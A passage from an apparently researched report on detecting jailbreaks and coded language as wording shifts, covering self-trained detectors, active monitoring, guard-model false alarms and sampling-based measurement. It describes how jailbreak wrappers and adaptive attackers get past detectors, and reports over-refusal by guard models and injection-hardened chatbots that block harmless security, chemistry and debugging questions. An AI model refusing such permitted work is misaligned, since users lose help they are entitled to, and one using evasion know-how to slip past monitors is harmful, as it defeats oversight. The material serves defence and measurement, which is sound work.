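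This reduced misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was as good as having people label every prompt.

Self-training works when each week's jailbreaks are similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to recognize them. Suppose wording is a position on a line, jailbreaks move one unit a week, and the detector recognizes anything within three units of its latest examples. A detector retrained weekly keeps up, but one retrained every five weeks labels prompts four and five units away as harmless and then learns from those mistakes. If jailbreaks jumped ten units at once, even weekly retraining would fail.

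Self-training was much less reliable when people labelled only the first week instead of the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training and 4.4% with monthly self-training, compared with 4.5% without retraining. When it was retrained on human labels, either weekly or monthly, it missed only 0.2%. The self-trained detector that started with one week of labels could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

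Discarding data also made the detector worse. When the researchers had a full month of labels but retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, the share of jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. They ran these extra tests only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

The data probably make self-training look better than it would be in practice. More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from the 76 wrappers, and votes on a website usually change gradually. Once the detector has learned a wrapper, it can recognize the same text around a different request, but real users may edit their wrappers more.

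### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, tests what a suspicious prompt does. A moderation tool first selects prompts to which the chatbot gave a harmful answer. A language model then separates each prompt's wrapper from the request inside it. The system puts ten known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the wrapper and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

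At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring found 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, and the self-trained detector found 99.8%. Active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. But it did better than the self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the data, finding 40% of the prompts of one kind and 59% of the other, compared with 9% and 12%.

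Active monitoring is better suited to alerting human reviewers than to blocking prompts. It starts only after the chatbot has answered, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer. A false positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false reports per million harmless requests, and a detector trained on those reports would learn their errors. One false report was about a request to summarize research on how parents learn about child abuse. A reviewer could quickly dismiss that report, and could add any new jailbreak to the detector's training data.

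This method also helps harmless users. Someone who puts an innocent question inside a borrowed jailbreak will usually get an innocent answer, so the first step will exclude the prompt.

### What if harmless users adopted the wording of jailbreaks?

Piet and colleagues assume that the right label for a prompt never changes, so what they call concept drift is actually covariate shift. The assumption is reasonable for a wrapper around a plainly harmful request, but the right label can change when a deployer changes its rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, so the right label for some questions changed from "block" to "allow" although their wording stayed the same.

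The benchmark also provides little evidence about harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The researchers left out JailbreakHub's benign prompts because they came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and world-building, which are not typical of chatbot use. They also removed 1,036 role-play prompts that could not serve as reusable jailbreaks. This made the dataset cleaner but probably removed many of the prompts most likely to cause false alarms.

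WildChat may contain some harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, but nobody counted them. Some of its "benign" requests may also be failed jailbreaks, and if the detector flagged one, the study would wrongly count a false alarm.

The study also leaves out attackers who know about the detector and adapt to it. They might change their wording too quickly for weekly retraining to keep up.

Self-training could make matters worse for harmless users. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1,000 prompts a week and that the detector relies on it alone. Let θ be the detector's estimate of the share of those prompts that are jailbreaks, and suppose it flags all of them if θ is above 0.5. At first, 95% are jailbreaks. Then harmless users adopt the phrase, and the share falls to 10%. Retraining on that week's prompts with human labels would reduce θ to 0.1, and the false alarms would stop. With the detector's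 own labels, retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = 1 if θₜ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The true share doesn't appear in this formula. The detector would keep flagging 900 harmless prompts a week and counting each as a caught jailbreak. If θ started below 0.5, the detector would instead learn to treat the 100 real jailbreaks as harmless.

A detector that considers the whole prompt might correctly label a harmless request that contains jailbreak wording. Self-training would then add useful harmless examples. Piet and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, but they could do so by adding such requests to the later months of data and comparing self-training with training on human labels.

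### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Some guard models react more to individual words than to the request. *InjecGuard* (2024) studies this problem, which it calls "over-defense", in detectors of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI system processes. Its test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore".

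*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several guard models on NotInject, a set of benign prompts. Granite flagged two of the 113 prompts with one suspicious word (1.8%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.6%). Qwen3Guard went from none to four, and Llama Guard 4 from none to three. Two other models flagged nothing. A filter that never flags anything would get the same result, so these scores need to be read alongside miss rates.

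Training a chatbot to resist injected instructions can have a similar effect. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless samples. StruQ refused about 70%, including instructions for ignoring whitespace when comparing versions of a file. SecAlign refused 3.3–6.7% of samples on general subjects but 45–65% of those about security. Security professionals would therefore have harmless questions refused more often than other users.

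*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found another shortcut in models trained to resist attacks. When a prompt contained five harmless questions, these models did worse on the later ones.

These tests show that the false alarms in the self-training example are plausible. They don't measure how often ordinary users are affected, because the prompts were chosen to contain suspicious words.

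### Other ways guard models fail

Detectors can also learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With one model, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across the four main models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

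The same concern applies to *JailbreaksOverTime*, because its jailbreaks and benign requests come from different sources. Some of the detector's accuracy may come from recognizing the style of a jailbreak site. But Fomin's classifiers worked differently from Piet and colleagues' detector, so the gap may be a different size for that detector.

A guard model can become less accurate even if people's wording stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies classifiers that use embeddings, the numbers another AI model uses to represent a text. Updating that model can change the numbers for the same prompt, so the classifier receives input unlike what it was trained on. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports that small changes of this kind can destroy accuracy while the classifier's confidence stays high.

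Without new labels, a deployer may not notice that a detector has become less accurate. Leong tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of artificial shifts in the prompts, after about 40 prompts on average. But these shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so an alarm showed only that the scores had changed, not that the classifier had become less accurate. With more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

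Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look specifically for new attack methods. For each prompt Xᵣ and known attack source k, they calculate pₖ(Xᵣ), roughly the share of stored prompts from that source that are at least as unusual as the new one. They then average the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and take the smallest result:

C = minₖ (1/10) Σ −log pₖ(Xᵣ).

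C is high only if no known source explains the recent prompts. The monitor raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources, while a version that used the full history detected 64.8%. With either version added, an existing defence stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded.

Their streams contained only attack prompts. In mixed traffic, a harmless user's unusual wording might also be unlike every known attack.

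### False alarms on live AI traffic

Anthropic reports the share of all queries in live traffic that its classifiers refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% |
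| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% |
| Cheap first classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% |
| Classifier based on the chatbot's internal activity, then an external one | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial run on real traffic. Although it isn't a false positive rate, it sets a limit on one. If R is the share of queries refused and b the base rate, then

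R = b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR, so FPR ≤ R/(1 − b).

When harmful queries are very rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, or 500 per million harmless queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for an earlier system. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so the new design can't explain most of the difference.

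The first two systems in the table were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat but refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of live queries. A false positive rate measured on WildChat, as in *JailbreaksOverTime*, may therefore be quite different from the rate on another service.

A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the earlier system, reports false positive rates of 1.5% on one set of chemistry exam questions and 26% on a harder set. If 0.2% of all queries were advanced chemistry questions, and a filter wrongly refused a quarter of them but nothing else, it would wrongly refuse only 0.05% of all queries.

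Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the safeguards covered more subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must have blocked more than a third of these harmless questions.

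Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says its classifiers are not intended to block debugging, so a programmer who rewords a blocked debugging request is practicing benign evasion.

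Anthropic doesn't say how much the false positive rate rose. OpenAI also warns that its classifiers may affect legitimate cybersecurity work while it calibrates them, but it doesn't give a rate.

The new biology rules followed in August. Anthropic later reported that the safeguards on Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. An accurate false positive rate from June would have been out of date within weeks because Anthropic changed the classifiers.

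## How can a deployer track shifting language and respond to it?

To find out what its filter misses, a deployer needs people to label a random sample of everything users write, not just the posts the filter flags. Between samples, signals that take less work to collect, such as a sudden rise in an unfamiliar spelling, can show where to look, but not how much harm is getting through.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Labour | Privacy cost |
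|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled random sample | Missed harm and false alarms | Rare terms, and codes the reviewers don't know | High | Reviewers read posts by people nobody suspects |
| Test sets dated by month | Errors that grow as language changes | Anything absent from the samples | Moderate | The deployer keeps old posts |
| Measure of input change | New words and sudden changes in frequency | Whether a change is harmful, and new meanings of old words | Low | Low if the deployer keeps only word counts |
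| Search for new terms and senses | Codes the filter doesn't know | Codes confined to small groups | Moderate | Software processes many people's messages |
| Refusals followed by rewording | Harmless requests that the filter blocks | People who give up, leave or reword in advance | Moderate | The deployer links one person's messages |
| Appeals | Wrongful removals and blocks | Missed harm, and decisions nobody contests | High | Users may reveal personal details to explain themselves |

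### Labelling a random sample

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts a week and 5,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.5%. Its filter flags 20,000 posts, including 4,500 of the harmful ones, so its false negative rate is 10%. The deployer knows only how many posts the filter flagged. To estimate the other figures, it draws 10,000 posts at random and has reviewers label them without seeing the filter's results.

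The sample of 10,000 posts will contain about 50 harmful ones. If the filter missed 5 of them, the estimated false negative rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The interval is this wide because only the harmful posts count towards the estimate.

The same sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate, because it contains about 9,950 harmless posts. If the filter flagged 155 of them, the rate is 1.6%, with an interval from about 1.3% to 1.8%.

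The labelling takes about 83 hours at half a minute per post. The reviewers need to know how people currently use coded terms in each language and community. They should also be able to answer "I don't know this term" and pass the post to someone who does, because a reviewer who has to guess may label a disguised threat as harmless.

### Oversampling the uncertain posts

The deployer can get a narrower interval from the same 10,000 labels by checking more of the posts that are likely to be harmful. It divides the week's posts into three groups by filter score, labels a different share of each, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

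| Group | Posts | Labelled | Posts represented by each label | Harmful posts found | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 225 | 4,500 |
| Not flagged, score just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 19 | 380 |
| Not flagged, low score | 960,000 | 8,000 | 120 | 1 | 120 |

If group h has N posts, of which reviewers label n and find k missed harmful ones, the estimated number of missed posts is

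M = Σ (Nₕ/nₕ)kₕ, summed over the unflagged groups.

Here M is 20 × 19 + 120 × 1 = 500, and the false negative rate is 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10%, as before. But reviewers have found 20 missed posts instead of 5, so the interval narrows to roughly 6–17%.

The estimate is least reliable for the low-scoring group, where a single post accounts for 120 of the 500 estimated misses. The estimate would have been 7.8% if reviewers had found no misses there and 12.1% if they had found two. Posts with a new coded term that the filter scores as clearly harmless will fall into this group, so a deployer that labelled only uncertain posts would never discover the term.

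The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Its software selects each item with a probability roughly proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score, then gives the item a weight inversely proportional to that probability. For three kinds of violation, this way of selecting items raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

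In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a base rate of 0.5%, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Relying on the score more heavily eventually widened the interval. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, rather than the share of violating content that its filters miss. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, applied a similar method to missed content. They simulated a filter on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic, and found that grouping the comments well cut the number of labels needed by up to half. They use "false negative rate" to mean the harmful share of unflagged content,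 which would be about 0.05% in the example above, not 10%.

### When the reviewers are wrong

A few labelling mistakes can greatly inflate an estimate of missed harm. About 9,800 of the 10,000 posts in the simple random sample are unflagged. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they will add about 10 false misses to the 5 real ones. The measured false negative rate will then be 15/60, or 25%, instead of 10%.

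This error is easy to correct because a second reviewer needs to check only the 15 apparent misses. The opposite error, when reviewers don't recognize a coded threat, is much harder to find because the threat stays among thousands of posts labelled harmless. The filter then seems better than it is.

Dobi and colleagues express both errors in one formula. If θ is the true prevalence, r the share of violations that a labeller recognizes and f the labeller's false positive rate, the measured prevalence is

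rθ + f(1 − θ).

When θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false.

Pinterest now has language models do most of the labelling, which cuts the cost per thousand labels by about 95%, and people check a random subsample. The savings let it measure prevalence daily. But if the labelling model doesn't recognise a new coded term, r falls for posts that contain it, and measured prevalence may stay flat while the harm spreads. People familiar with the term therefore need to check some of the posts the model labels harmless as well as some it labels harmful.

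Changes in how reviewers work can also look like changes in what users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to better reviewer training and new review procedures. A deployer can tell the two apart by having reviewers assess the same set of old posts before and after such a change.

### What platforms publish

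The figures platforms publish don't show how much coded harm their filters miss. One common figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rate had passed 97% by 2021, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) concedes that it doesn't show what the company misses. A filter that caught one hateful post in a hundred could have a proactive rate of 100% if nobody reported the others.

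Meta prefers to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, which includes content that enforcement missed. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement. YouTube publishes a similar figure, which Google's *Transparency Report* calls the violative view rate. Both measures count views, so a coded threat that ten people read barely changes either figure, even if one of the ten is the target.

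A platform's rate can also change because its rules do. In 2025, YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says this slightly raised the violative view rate. More videos now broke a rule, even though the videos themselves hadn't become worse.

Meta also reports precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. In mid-2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that its mistakes were less than 0.1% of all content produced. This error rate is much lower mainly because the denominator includes all the content Meta took no action on. Neither figure measures how often Meta wrongly removes harmless posts that contain coded terms.

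European Union law requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated systems, but accuracy can also mislead. In the simulation by Wei and colleagues, a ten-keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. They recommend reporting precision together with recall, which is 1 minus the false negative rate as defined here.

### Test sets dated by month

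A deployer gets more from its labelled samples if it keeps each month's sample as a separate test set and never trains the filter on it. It can then run the current filter on older samples to see whether retraining has made it worse at catching terms it used to catch, and run an old filter on newer samples to see how fast a filter goes out of date.

Suppose a filter built in March misses 5 of 50 harmful posts from that month and 12 of 50 from September. The rise from 10% to 24% could be chance, but it would be hard to dismiss as chance if three months of samples from each period showed the same rates (15 of 150 and 36 of 150).

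To find the cause, current reviewers can relabel some of the March posts without seeing the original labels. If they change many of the labels, then the rules, the meaning of some terms, or the reviewers' standards have changed, and the filter may need new labels for old posts. If they agree with the old labels, new wording is the more likely cause, and the filter needs new examples.

Piet and colleagues built their dated collection of jailbreaks from public sources because privacy restrictions prevented them from testing on AI companies' real traffic. A deployer has that traffic, but users who delete a post expect it to be gone. Removing the post from an old test set makes later results slightly less comparable with earlier ones. Deleting it is still usually the better choice, since one post rarely affects the result.

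### Measuring change in the wording

Between labelled samples, a deployer can compare how often people use each word. One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be word i's share of all words in a reference month, qᵢ its share now and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

Any term with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the two months have identical word shares and 1 if they have no words in common. Some other measures become infinite when a word appears for the first time, so they are awkward to use with new spellings.

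In a small example with only the words "kill" and "unalive", "unalive" rises from 10% of their combined uses to 40%. The average shares are then 75% for "kill" and 25% for "unalive", and the divergence is about 0.09. "Unalive" contributes about 0.07 of that, so it would come first in a list of words ranked by contribution.

The divergence would be 0.09 whether the extra posts were tributes to dead relatives or threats. The formula uses word frequencies but no labels, so it can't distinguish harmless change from harmful change. It can also miss harmful change completely. If drug dealers replaced winter-goods sellers as the main users of the snowflake emoji and used it just as often, the emoji would contribute nothing to the divergence.

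Small changes can also be hard to see in the total. If "kill" and "unalive" together make up one word in a thousand, the same shift adds only about 0.00009 to the divergence for the whole vocabulary, and an election or a holiday could easily add more. The ranked list is therefore more useful than the total. It also takes few resources to produce and is fairly private, since the deployer needs only counts and can exclude words that very few people used.

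### Finding new terms and new senses

Someone still has to establish what the candidate terms on a frequency list mean. Cui and colleagues collected candidates for their Chinese lexicon from three sources: websites where users explain slang, earlier research datasets, and Weibo comments on contentious subjects. One language model picked out possible new terms from the comments, and another used search results to judge whether each term had a harmful meaning. Human reviewers then checked the terms in two rounds, with different people in the second.

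A deployer could follow the researchers' steps every month. For each term, they recorded the old meaning, the current meaning, the origin and an example, which would help a moderator who had never heard the term. A deployer can also look for new senses of old words by comparing the words that appear near them over time. For example, a snowflake emoji that used to appear beside "skiing" and now appears beside prices deserves a closer look.

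AI companies can search for patterns without a list of suspicious words. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that processes conversations in four steps:

1. Claude extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. The system groups similar conversations.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary that leave out private details.
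4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

Anthropic compared the groups that Clio marked as concerning with those that its existing classifiers flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their résumés, programmers asking about security, and players discussing combat in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

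Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it may be a poor tool for finding coded terms. If Claude understands that "unalive" refers to suicide, it will probably just write "suicide" in the summary. If it doesn't understand a term, the conversation may end up in the wrong group. Clio also hides groups below a minimum size to protect privacy, which would exclude a coded term that only a few people use.

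In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which outside researchers used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations per project. The results depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of each study, but an outside researcher would need those categories to study benign evasion.

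Summaries don't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical conversations and recovered the private medical details in up to 65% of cases. The attack succeeded less often when the system processed more conversations. An outside audit of Anthropic's pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. Another system, *Urania* (2025), uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. The same limit makes rare patterns harder to find, so a deployer can't have both strong privacy and early warning of a code that five people use.

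### Refusals followed by rewording

Rewording after a refusal can reveal false alarms that nobody reports. A deployer would record each refused message and the user's next one, have a model select pairs that seem to make the same request in different words, and ask people to label a random sample of those pairs.

Suppose one rule causes 2,000 refusals in a week and 600 users reword their requests. If reviewers label 200 of the 600 pairs of original and reworded requests and judge 150 harmless, about 450 people probably reworded a harmless request because of that rule. The 95% interval is roughly 410 to 485. A deployer could rank its rules by this number and correct the worst ones.

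Each pair also shows which new wording replaced the old. Adding the new wording to the filter would repeat the original mistake by blocking harmless users again, so the deployer should first check whether most people who use that wording are harmless.

This record leaves out anyone who rewords before the first attempt, as experienced users tend to do. It also requires the deployer to link a person's messages, some of them about illness, sex or crime. Deleting the text soon afterward and keeping only the rule and the label would reduce the privacy risk.

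In the pilot at Anthropic, researchers at Oxford found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in conversations where users pushed back. Their categories were too broad to separate honest explanations from attempts to avoid a filter.

Counting blocked messages can't replace this kind of record, because the count can fall either when players become more polite or when they learn to disguise their words. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that warnings and short chat suspensions reduced filtered messages by 5% in experiments. Penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%. This favours politeness as the explanation, because other players can report a disguised insult that the filter misses.

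### Appeals

An appeal gives the deployer the user's own account of what a post meant, which none of the other methods provides. A moderator who doesn't know a term can learn what it means from the person who used it.

Appeals are a poor basis for estimating error rates, though. In the sampling example, the filter wrongly flags 15,500 posts a week. If users appeal 2% of those flags and 1% of the correct ones, the deployer will receive 355 appeals and should uphold 310 of them. Those 310 are only 2% of the mistakes, and the 87% success rate is higher than the share of all flags that are wrong, which is 78%.

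Evasion also reduces appeals, because a user who writes "unalive" and avoids removal has nothing to appeal. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that the filter has improved or that more people have learned to work around it. Users also can't appeal a demotion they don't know about, and most of the AI tools whose policies Gao and colleagues examined didn't clearly offer appeals.

Reviewing a random sample of removals avoids this self-selection, and Meta bases its precision figure on sampled content. Meta says two people may review the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. Appeals are still worth paying for, because reviewing a sample corrects the statistics but doesn't restore most of the wrongly removed posts.

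### Adding terms or retraining

Adding a term to a word list is the fastest response. Roblox's rules-based system can block new kinds of violation within minutes of a real-world event. A list is also cheap, and a moderator can easily explain why a message matched.

A list of banned terms blocks every use of a term, so it works best for terms with almost no harmless use. Harmful users can also switch to a term that isn't on the list. If each ban had an expiry date, the deployer would have to check recent posts before renewing it, so a term wouldn't stay blocked after its harmful use had faded.

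Retraining a classifier on recent examples can teach it that the same term is harmless in one post and harmful in another. Retraining takes longer, though, and depends on accurate labels. Frequent retraining on the classifier's own labels can preserve its mistakes. Examples from user reports have a different bias, since people sometimes report posts out of spite.

A case about emojis shows why new training data may not be enough. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to attack Black people. According to the Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, 12 people reported one post and 62 reported the other. Meta's classifiers identified the content but took no action, and human reviewers left both posts up after appeals, so the difficulty was in judging what the emojis meant in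 context.

In February 2026, the Board told Meta to audit its training data periodically and include new hateful uses of emojis in all languages. It also wanted reviewers with the right language and regional expertise. Meta replied in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, that it generally updates the data daily and continuously monitors its classifiers' precision.

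Precision wouldn't reveal this problem, because it covers only posts that Meta acts on. A classifier could miss every hateful emoji and still have a precision of 100%. Meta had also told the Board that it now uses language models to recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. These checks can prevent false alarms but can't find the posts the classifiers miss. Meta has since said that it will use more advanced AI to interpret code words, slang and emojis, alongside its classifiers and human reviewers.

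### Using context, outputs and conduct

A filter that reads context or searches the web can interpret a term without being retrained. The main objections are cost, delay and privacy, since a web search may send part of a private message to another company.

Roblox limits the cost by using large models only when its smaller, specialized ones are uncertain. It says the combination detects leetspeak better and has cut the rate of missed attempts to share or request personal information by a factor of 20. Roblox doesn't say what the rate was before, or how the change affected false alarms. Like sampling only uncertain posts, this design misses new codes that a small model confidently misreads as harmless, because the large model never receives them.

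A deployer can also judge what an AI system produces or what a user does. Judging the output can work no matter how the user worded the request. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio revealed a pattern across the accounts that rewording one prompt wouldn't have hidden.

Judging conduct also benefits harmless users, because an odd spelling then matters less. But monitoring conduct requires more data about each person, and a pattern may become clear only after some harm has occurred. Volunteers who post the same charity appeal can also resemble a spam network. Threats and racial abuse do harm through their wording, so the deployer still has to interpret the words.

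### Reducing the reasons to evade

Of these responses, only cutting false alarms directly reduces harmless users' reasons for disguising their words. It lowers p, the risk of a penalty for using the plain word, in the formula (p − q)L > c. If a penalty costs a creator $500 and p falls from 2% to 1.2% while q stays at 1%, the expected saving from rewording falls from $5 to $1.

However, users act on what they believe p is. If a deployer quietly fixes its filter, users may keep evading it for months, so the deployer should also announce which subjects and words are safe and tell users when it demotes a post. Even then, some people will keep writing "unalive" out of habit. None of the studies cited here measures how much evasion falls after a filter improves.

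A serious objection to loosening filters is that it helps offenders. Suppose the deployer in the sampling example raises the threshold, which halves false alarms to 7,750 a week but increases missed harmful posts from 500 to 800. This change is worthwhile only if a missed post does less than about 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of swearing, but not of credible threats or help with weapons.

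Meta's experience since loosening its rules and enforcement in January 2025 illustrates the dispute. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta claimed to have halved its moderation mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a later report in which targeted hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000.

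Comparing counts from before and after a change can't separate the effects of the change from those of political events. A drop in mistaken removals also doesn't necessarily mean the filter is more accurate, because halving all removals would halve the mistaken ones even if accuracy stayed the same.

A deployer can often reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by having a better model or a person recheck flagged posts. If the second check clears 70% of the 15,500 harmless posts and wrongly clears 2% of the 4,500 harmful ones, it prevents 10,850 false alarms and lets through 90 harmful posts. That is about 120 false alarms prevented per additional miss, compared with 26 from raising the threshold alone. This approach requires 20,000 extra checks a week and adds some delay.

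Roblox's rephrasing feature lowers L, the loss when a filter acts, instead of p. Roblox used to replace profanity with hash marks, but it now turns "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!", so teammates still get the message. Everyone in the chat receives a notice that the text has changed. This gives players less reason to try another spelling if they only want to communicate, but not if they want to swear. The feature can also misstate what someone meant, and Roblox acknowledges that it won't always rephrase messages perfectly.

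### The risk of chilling lawful speech

Tracking coded language could discourage people from discussing sensitive subjects. A person who knows that a company studies reworded questions about abortion or suicide may decide not to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that some users might find a system like Clio invasive, even with its privacy protections.

The same tools can find lawful criticism. One of the five risk categories in Cui and colleagues' lexicon covers indirect references to politically or socially sensitive issues. Their example is a veiled allusion to Hitler, but a government could use the same process to collect new nicknames for its leaders. A deployer can limit this risk by searching only for terms connected with specific, published rules.

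It also matters whether the deployer uses its measurements to punish individuals. Pinterest never acts against a post or user based on labels from its prevalence sample. Anthropic doesn't use Clio's results for automated enforcement, but its safety staff can use a suspicious group of conversations to identify accounts for review. That makes Clio more useful against organized abuse but also gives ordinary users more reason to worry about it.

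Keeping the sample completely separate from account enforcement is hard to defend when a reviewer finds a credible threat to someone's life in a random sample. A deployer could make a narrow exception for such emergencies and publish it in advance, so people who disguise harmless words know that taking part in the sample won't put their accounts at risk.
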